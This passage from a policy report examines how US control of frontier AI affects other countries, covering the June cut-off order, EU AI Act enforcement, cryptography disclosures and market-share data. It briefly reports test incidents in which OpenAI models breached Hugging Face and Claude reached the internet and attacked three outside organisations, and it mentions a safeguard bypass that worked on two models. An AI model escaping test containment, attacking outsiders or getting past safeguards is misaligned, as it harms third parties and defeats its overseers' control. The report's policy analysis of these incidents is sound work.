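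The order has had a similar effect on European politics. Semafor reported that it united European leaders in calling for European frontier models, and in October Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, wrote that the brief shutoff had increased demand for AI sovereignty. Despite Europe's dependence, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition in November to closer cooperation on American terms.

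### Early knowledge of new dangers

A country with full access to every model on the market can still learn about a danger late. In the clearest case, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies told the US government first. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to it promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their statement does not mention any other government.

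The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier, from American agencies. On 2 December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US bodies had announced discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say that the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography do not share the weaknesses.

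Foreign governments then said different amounts about what they knew:

- **Britain** had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that it was new and valid. He said that questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". The prime minister's office endorsed the NSA's assessment, as The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported.
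- **Canada** published guidance on 5 December. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) says that recent AI research "could affect" some types of cryptography and that the centre is monitoring developments. The guidance does not confirm a discovery or mention an American briefing, though Canada belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and may have received one.
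- **The European Union** has not publicly confirmed a briefing. On 7 December, Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, reported that European cybersecurity officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of Europe's digital infrastructure.

Britain is the only foreign government publicly known to have received a briefing, and the United States decided when to give it. By contrast, Britain had learned about Fable 5's safeguards from its own tests.

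There are good reasons to tell few people about a weakness before anyone can fix it. Because the remedy is public, a government can begin replacing old encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Without the details, though, it has more trouble deciding what to replace first. The order matters because, as the Canadian guidance explains, attackers can collect encrypted information now and unlock it later. A diplomatic message sent before the old encryption is replaced could remain exposed for as long as its contents are sensitive.

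Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Canada's target for high-priority systems is 2031, and Britain's is the end of 2030. Comparing these dates overstates the value of early knowledge, because a government has far more old equipment to replace than an AI company, and Britain kept its timetable after the American briefing. Whitehouse also said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

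Another reason for other governments to want their own assessment is that the NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. It could therefore exploit a weakness abroad while repairing it at home. There is no public evidence that it has done so with these discoveries, but a government that receives its information from the NSA cannot easily check. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals, which makes the conduct of states the main concern.

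The companies made these discoveries with unreleased models, so guaranteed access to commercial models would not have given other countries this knowledge. To learn of such a danger at the same time as the US government, a foreign government would need an agreement with the developers covering what they find during testing, and the US government would have to let them honour it.

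## Can countries regulate models built elsewhere?

A country can ban a foreign model from its market or set conditions on its sale. It cannot force a provider to supply the model, and it seldom influences how the provider trains it. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the companies that build models, and in December 2026 it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

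### The limits of market power

A country can regulate a foreign provider mainly because the provider wants access to its market. A provider that wants Brazilian customers has to accept Brazilian rules, because Brazil can fine it or block its service. These threats don't work on a provider that has already left, whether by choice or on its home government's orders. When the June order cut off European users, the European Commission could only assess the effects and ask for fair treatment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

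Blocking a model also hurts the country that does it, since its residents lose access just as they would if the provider's home state had cut them off. A country with a large market can more credibly threaten a block than one with a small market because the provider would lose more revenue.

Regulators abroad also tend to get involved only after a model has been trained. A model acquires its main abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, as Schwab and colleagues point out. If a model has learned to give useful help with a biological weapon, a foreign government can punish people who ask for that help, but it had no part in the developer's decisions about what to train the model on or how to test it.

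### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how far non-host governments have gone. Their twenty jurisdictions are the EU and nineteen others, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

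- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models or checking claims about them;
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Where a complete search found no rule, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

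Binding rules on evaluation are rarer still. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models or checking claims, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by simulating attacks. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act.

Korea's law is hard to reconcile with the statement in Schwab and colleagues' summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The inconsistency may arise because the Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", a category that covers companies that use models as well as those that build them. Korea is best treated as a partial exception. Its law also covers fewer models than the EU's. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training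 took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can contest this. Korea requires 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions.

Eleven jurisdictions in the study have an evaluation body, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has the expertise to test frontier models, but it tests those that companies choose to submit and has no enforcement powers. If it had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before the launch, it could have warned Anthropic but could not have ordered a delay.

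Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

The 22 per cent figure measures how many provisions are binding, not how much effect they have. One article of the AI Act may matter more than dozens of guidelines. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have stronger rules that they do not publish. Guidance can also influence companies without being legally binding. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". That pressure probably works best on companies that need the ministry's goodwill, which a developer in California may not need.

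### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The AI Act binds any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, explains. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office now has the powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

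- **Information (Article 91).** It can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can examine a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code.
- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.
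- **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three per cent of annual worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Unlike a ban, a fine punishes the provider without taking the model away from Europeans. But none of these powers allows the Commission to require a provider to offer a model in Europe.

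Article 93 also lets a provider under investigation offer to address a risk, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. The US Commerce Department obtained commitments from Anthropic in June in a somewhat similar way, by threatening the company with a penalty. A published statute sets out the European procedure, so a provider knows beforehand what the Commission can demand.

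The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Schwab and colleagues report that the office already buys outside expertise from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

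### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first hard case comes from incidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating. Drawing on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

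On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from regulating testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did, it would have more practical reason to pursue the case, but not necessarily more legal authority.

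The lawyers think the EU can regulate a model that is on sale but not the experiments that come before, even when an experiment harms outsiders. If the Commission is right instead, a European authority will have some say in how laboratories in California contain their models before release.

American pressure could also affect the outcome. A recent example concerns the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In October the United States renewed a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened enforcement of that Act, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media. Washington could make the same threat over AI. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, already argues that the AI Act burdens American companies disproportionately and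 could weaken them against China.

However, this inquiry may be harder to attack as protectionism because it concerns models that broke into other organisations' systems. The White House responded to the same kind of incident by having the companies sign its own Accord.

### The Brussels effect

A successful investigation could help people far outside the EU through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to apply EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper to maintain than several. In the usual example, companies rebuilt their systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and then had little reason to run systems with weaker protections elsewhere.

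Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that AI is different because the model is costly to build but can remain the same everywhere, while the documents that accompany it are cheap to vary. A provider can therefore give European regulators a full risk assessment and disclose as little as possible in other countries. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the same choice for a compliance team, which can prepare a package for Europe alone or one that other regulators can also use.

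The argument for a strong Brussels effect starts from rules that require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice are rules of this kind. (The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.) On this view, the Code becomes a worldwide minimum for its signatories because adapting a model to each market is expensive. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception to his argument if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many EU requirements will involve changing the model.

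Some safety measures, such as the safety classifiers on Fable 5, involve more than paperwork but don't change the model itself. A provider could tighten them for European users alone, so a European rule about what a model may answer could leave answers elsewhere unchanged. The table gives a rough guide to which changes would spread beyond Europe.

| What a rule changes | Could a provider confine the change to Europe? |
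|---|---|
| Risk assessments and disclosures | Yes, cheaply |
| Safety classifiers and account checks | Yes, because they are separate from the weights |
| Training | Only by testing and maintaining a second version |
| Containment of a model during tests | Hardly, because the tests take place before the model goes to any market |

By this reasoning, the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could have an unusually wide effect, because a lab that made its test environments more secure to satisfy the Commission would protect everyone an escaped model might attack. But the research exemption may leave the Commission without authority over containment during testing.

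There is little evidence so far of how providers will behave. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article written soon after the EU adopted the Act, described any worldwide effect as too early to measure. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) found the effect less apparent than it had been for online shopping and social media. Both were written before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

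EU law can also spread when other governments copy it, but no other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' study has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Switzerland has written very few rules of its own, and an expert who reviewed the findings attributed this to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

### Should countries regulate use instead?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that non-host countries should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop models. He expects any developer that finds European enforcement burdensome to enlist the US administration against it. He thinks rules such as the GDPR took hold because technical officials could negotiate them before many politicians were paying attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

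Leicht also thinks that trying to regulate foreign models does harm. A country that uses its limited influence with Washington on frontier regulation has less left to pursue its own interests, and Americans become more hostile to safety rules in general when they see foreigners trying to constrain their companies. He wants governments to focus on the effects of AI at home. For example, they could fund defences against criminals who misuse models, and prepare for income to move from their own workers to American AI companies, which they cannot easily tax.

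One objection is that the AI Act only sets conditions for selling a model in Europe. Leicht replies that this makes little difference in practice, because developers cannot afford to leave such a large market or build a wholly separate product for it. This argument depends on a strong Brussels effect. If providers can satisfy the EU with extra documents and a European filter, the Act intrudes less on American development than Leicht suggests, but it also achieves less.

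Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends. Their rules mainly cover government purchasing, online platforms, banks and other users of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful outcome. The researchers see this as a deliberate choice of what to govern, not a failed attempt to control developers. Their reply rebuts the suggestion that non-host governments have put most of their effort into regulating frontier AI. It does not show that these governments could influence developers if they tried, and the scarcity of binding duties on developers is consistent with Leicht's view.

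Regulating how AI is used can change how companies behave. After Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. Japan's government purchasing guidelines require suppliers to test their systems and retest them after a major update to the underlying model.

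But these rules often depend on reporting systems that governments built for other purposes. A bank may have to tell its supervisor about a data breach or a suspicious transaction, but it may have no duty to report a model that gives thousands of customers bad advice. The bank also cannot see what the developer learned in testing, so it may not know which problems to look for.

Schwab and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which governments attach consequences to the evaluations they already carry out. For instance, a health ministry could refuse to buy any system built on a model that failed its national institute's tests. This would require no treaty or authority over the developer, although the institute would still need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model thoroughly.

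The European inquiry will test Leicht's prediction. Requests for information place little burden on a developer, so they are weak evidence against it. A large fine, or an order to change how a company tests its models, would be much stronger evidence if it survived American opposition.

### American state laws

Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to SB 53, a 2025 California law. SB 53 was the first state law aimed at developers of frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The details below come from Schwab and colleagues, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

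| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

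People in other countries benefit from these laws because they use the same models. A regulator in Nairobi can read the safety framework that a developer publishes for California, and if an Illinois audit leads a company to fix a weakness in its model, Kenyan users get the improved version too. Most people in other countries have no domestic law that does as much. Among the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, which do not include the United States or China, only the EU has a law in force that requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

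The protection has gaps. Incident reports go to state authorities, and foreign governments have no general right to see them. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The state laws also deal with safety, not access, so they would not have prevented the June cut-off.

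Like Europe, New York and Illinois regulate companies based mostly in California. But they can enforce their laws through American courts, and their voters help elect the Congress that could override those laws. Kenyans have no vote in any of these decisions, and Kenya's AI bill, which would put binding duties on developers, is still before parliament.

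## How does home-state control affect competition among providers?

A home state can move customers from one provider to another by deciding which models are sold and who may buy them. The June order seems to have moved few customers, but the data come mostly from American businesses and hardly cover the foreign customers named in Lutnick's letter.

### Rivals in the same country

The order covered two Anthropic models and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that this gave OpenAI an advantage without making the country safer. Cody cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded more often in the same test. The models were therefore comparable but not equal, which gives some support to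 the official who said that no competitor had reached the level of Mythos. The R Street Institute's narrower argument is harder to rebut, because it points out that the bypass the government cited also worked on GPT-5.5, so a policy based on that bypass should have covered both companies.

Officials can affect competition between American providers in at least three ways:

- **An order against one provider** takes its product off the market. Its customers have to use something else, and some may stay with the replacement.
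- **A list of trusted partners** limits a provider's sales to the organisations on it. Everyone else has to buy an older model or a competitor's.
- **A review before release** delays a provider's income from a new model and gives competitors time to catch up.

A delay does the most harm when it applies to only one company. Suppose a provider finishes a model 60 days before its American competitor. If both have to wait 30 days for a review, the first still leads by 60 days. If only the first has to wait, its lead falls to 30 days. Providers can reduce the delay by letting the government test a model while they finish their own tests.

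A delay that applies equally to all American providers still helps competitors whom the government does not review. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that China was about six months behind at the frontier, Axios reported. By that estimate, delaying every American model by 30 days would cut the lead by about a sixth.

The government did not consistently favour OpenAI, though. From 26 June, OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a week before OpenAI got permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly. Sam Altman said he did not like the government "picking winners and losers for access to AI", according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of how the order affected the use of rival models.

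### Amazon's double role

The order followed a report from Amazon. Elly Rostoum points out in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon also earns money by selling Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026), which summarised Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

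Amazon therefore lost a product when the order took effect, and put its own investment at risk. Its chief executive had also told the Treasury Secretary he was worried about other companies' models. These facts don't fit well with a plan to hurt a competitor. But Amazon might still have gained if its cloud customers had switched to Amazon's own models, and outsiders cannot tell how officials took that possibility into account.

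The process would have worked the same way for a company with worse motives. Any competitor can look for a weakness in a new model, usually find one, and report it to Washington. The government could guard against this by trying the reported method on every comparable model before it acts against one. Anthropic ran such a comparison after the order and found that GPT-5.5 produced the same results. If officials had done so on 12 June, they would have had to choose between restricting several companies and restricting none.

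### Did customers leave Anthropic?

Ramp, which issues payment cards to American businesses, publishes monthly estimates of how many of them pay each AI provider. The figures below come from its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The May figures are calculated from the changes Ramp reports for June.

| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
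|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

Anthropic gained customers in the month of the order and OpenAI did not. This is good evidence that customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, but there could still have been a smaller shift, because a business that kept its Claude subscription and moved half its work to GPT-5.5 would count as a customer of both.

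Spending data are more consistent with the order having had an effect. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on another company's card payments, gives Anthropic 48 per cent of AI spending in June and 68 per cent in July. OpenAI's share fell from 50 per cent to 30. Slash writes that Anthropic "retook" the lead, so June was apparently a low point, as one would expect if Anthropic had lost business because of the order. However, Slash's index of total AI spending also fell by about 40 per cent between May and June and then doubled in July. Large one-off bills cause some of these swings, and they could have lowered Anthropic's June share even if Lutnick's order had no effect.

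Fable 5 was also a smaller part of Anthropic's business than the alarm over its loss suggested. In the month after its return, it made up 6 per cent of the tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers measure and price use) that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 per cent of what they paid the company. If its share of revenue had been the same in June, losing it for 18 days would have cost Anthropic about half a per cent of a year's revenue, even if no customer had used Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The research firm Forrester also expected little direct loss, because companies had had only three days to build Fable into their systems.

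Ramp blames the low use on Fable's price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's best model. The order may have contributed indirectly. Fable came back with a classifier that sent more harmless programming requests to a weaker model, and *Quantitative Analysis* reports that users on the forum Hacker News complained of a "bait and switch". They were also angry about new usage limits and charges, which were Anthropic's own decisions.

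Later revenue figures point to ordinary competition, and a good new model seems to have affected revenue more than 18 days of export controls did. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second. Mowshowitz considers that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and Fable's data-retention rules, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The blogger Simon Willison, relaying a Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 per cent during the quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6.

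The Pentagon is the clearest case of a government moving business away from Anthropic. In mid-June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company over military use (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon was acting as a customer and had months to switch. The June order might have had similar results if it had also lasted for months.

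Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could still cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is little indication of how likely the harm is.

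Slash's data show no rush to pay for two providers after the order ended, even though the technology research company Gartner had warned on 15 June that governments would probably block models again. Among the software companies and start-ups in the data that spent meaningful amounts on AI, the share using both Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 27 per cent in June to 15 per cent in July. Some of the others may have had a fallback that Slash could not see, such as an account with a cloud company that offers many models.

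### Did foreign providers gain?

Commentators predicted that the order would help China. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected it to boost developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. James Lewis, also writing for CEPA, claimed that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic sources" and that China was the only real alternative, but he gave no sales figures to support this. Experts quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argued that improvised decisions about access were weakening Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad.

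The best public data for testing these claims come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives users access to hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* compared each developer's share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter in the four weeks around the order. It concluded that Anthropic had lost customers mainly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The table regroups the paper's figures to show the Chinese developers together.

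| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

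Z.ai gained share quickly, but the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly, so Z.ai seems to have taken most of its gain from other Chinese companies. Google, which the order did not cover, lost more of its share over the month than Anthropic did. Anthropic's traffic still grew, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's launch to 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the order, because the whole market was growing.

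The table's zeros for Z.ai cannot be right, since the same study counts about 63 billion tokens a day for an older GLM model in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the traffic. By the last week, about 5 per cent of the traffic went to developers not listed in the table, some of which may be Chinese. The release of GLM-5.2 also makes it hard to establish cause, because a strong new model at a tenth of Fable's price would have attracted users in any month.

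Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter well before June, so the order may have added to this trend but did not start it. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that they have risen from a small fraction of the platform's use to more than half since March. They held four of the top five places in the first half of June, according to Traders Union, and all five in mid-July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

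Counting tokens also exaggerates what American providers have lost, because Chinese models are cheap and businesses use them for large volumes of routine work. In August, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the money spent there. Ramp found that 4.5 per cent of American businesses that pay for AI used platforms like OpenRouter in January, rising to 5.8 per cent in June and 6.4 per cent in August. In June, 93 per cent of the businesses using these platforms also paid Anthropic. They were adding cheaper models for some tasks and keeping the expensive ones for others.

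The claim that the order drove foreign buyers to other suppliers still rests on opinion, because none of this evidence measures what happened in the countries the order was supposed to cut off. Ramp covers only American businesses, and the OpenRouter shares are not broken down by country. Neither source would show whether a European bank chose a Chinese or French model in June because it no longer trusted the US government.

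European developers certainly gained attention. Many politicians who responded to the order pointed to Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The article appeared four days after the order. Investors rarely arrange a deal of that size so quickly, so the talks had probably begun earlier, and the sum is weak evidence of the order's effect. The order may still have made investors more eager to close the deal, or governments more eager to become customers.

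Washington can also affect this competition by keeping foreign models out of the American market. GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, notes that the United States may restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a rule would protect American providers at home but would not reassure their customers abroad. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns in its filing of Chinese retaliation against American models, and of competitors in less regulated countries growing faster if Western rules tighten.

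### Companies that use the models

On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, giving them an advantage over competitors that were not cleared. An American bank on the list could use the strongest model available to search its payment software for flaws, while a German bank competing for the same clients could not.

The advantage was probably largest for companies that sell security. Cody reports that members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the shutdown. When they repaired widely used software, everyone benefited, including their competitors. But a security company on the list could advertise that it checks customers' systems with Mythos, while a foreign one could offer only a weaker model. A customer who switches suppliers for that reason may not switch back when the foreign company gets access a few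 months later.

Smaller American companies not on the list had the same disadvantage as foreign ones. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Ryan Brewer, who works at OpenAI, warned that only a handful of buildings in the San Francisco area would have access to frontier AI if the government continued in this way. That is an exaggeration, since the approved institutions included government agencies and companies in many industries. No public study has measured whether early access brought the approved companies more customers or higher profits. The exclusive period for Mythos 5 was also short compared with the months a large company can take to put new business software into use.

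### Does safety review protect the largest companies?

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. David Sacks made this kind of accusation when he said Anthropic was scaring people into regulation that suited it. The French AI and Digital Council feared the same outcome, in which a few actors would come to control a scarce resource, though its concern did not depend on anyone's motives. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that both the government's controls and Anthropic's own limits on access concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

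The argument is strongest about costs. If cooperating with a government review cost $10 million a year in engineers and computing time, Anthropic would spend less than 0.02 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue on it. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 10 per cent. In June Anthropic promised the government engineers and computing power, and a small developer would struggle to match that promise if officials came to expect it. Large companies can also get a Cabinet secretary on the telephone more easily, as Amazon did.

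Providers can also use safeguards against competitors. At first, Anthropic told Fable 5's users whenever it switched them to a weaker model, unless it suspected distillation. Researchers objected that this secretly held back work on open models. Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center. Protection against distillation serves security but also protects a provider's investment, so a regulator that made it compulsory would serve both purposes.

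The June order is a poor example of regulatory capture. It hurt Anthropic, the company Sacks had accused of wanting regulation, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked it for being "hoisted by its own petard". A company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to lose its best product with a few hours' warning. However, rules that hurt a large company can still make it harder for new ones to enter the market.

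R Street, which generally favours light regulation, objects more to the lack of published criteria than to government control itself. It argues that rules that look arbitrary encourage companies to game them and comply selectively. Rostoum asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and by what process, and notes that Anthropic itself wants an open and fair process based on technical evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

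Published rules would treat the leading providers more fairly than private letters do. If the same test, time limit and right to an explanation applied to all of them, OpenAI could not gain from a weakness in Anthropic's model that its own model shared, and Anthropic would know what it had to fix. Under private letters, small companies still bear the cost of dealing with the government, and they also have to guess what it wants.

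Even if the rules were the same for every company, a fee or a 30-day review would burden new companies more. A threshold based on what a model can do helps, because a small developer then faces no review until its model is dangerous enough to need one. The review programme that Trump ordered in June has such a threshold, but the threshold is classified, so start-ups cannot plan for it. The government could also pay for the tests. Sacks's charge therefore works better as an argument about who bears the burden of review than as an argument against review.

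### Providers' interest in foreign customers

American providers have a strong financial reason to resist cut-offs. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, foreign customers were paying about $60 million a day. An order against all of Anthropic's models would put all of that revenue at risk. The June order affected only two models. Amazon and Google would also lose part of their income from reselling the models, which gives Anthropic powerful allies. According to Traders Union, limits on foreign sales would undermine the growth that investors expect from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

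The government shares some of this interest. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht writes that Washington promotes AI exports partly to give American AI companies a lasting global revenue base, undercut China's exports, and improve American systems through wide use. Each cut-off works against all three.

These interests did not prevent the June order, although they may have helped to shorten it. Anthropic protested but obeyed within hours, because the penalties for disobeying could have exceeded anything it earned abroad. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could survive a long but temporary loss of foreign sales, and the government would not have to worry about its collapse.

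Better identity checks could weaken the providers' resistance. In June, Anthropic lost all its sales of Fable 5 because of the order. A provider that had verified its customers' nationality would lose much less by complying, because it could keep its American sales, which are about two-thirds of Anthropic's total.

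## Do open-weight models free users from home-state control?

Open-weight models protect users from a sudden cut-off, because no government can recall weights already downloaded. But users still depend on the developer for new versions, and the developer's home state can block their release. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so that decision usually rests with Beijing. The United States can also delay new versions by limiting the chips Chinese companies use for training.

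### What publication changes

Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a user who runs a downloaded model keeps their requests private and has a version that the provider cannot alter or discontinue. The home state can therefore no longer cut off access to that version or have it changed. It can still examine a model before publication and learn what the model can do before others find out. After publication, it can stop the release of the next version, restrict companies that host the current one, or forbid firms under its authority to use it.

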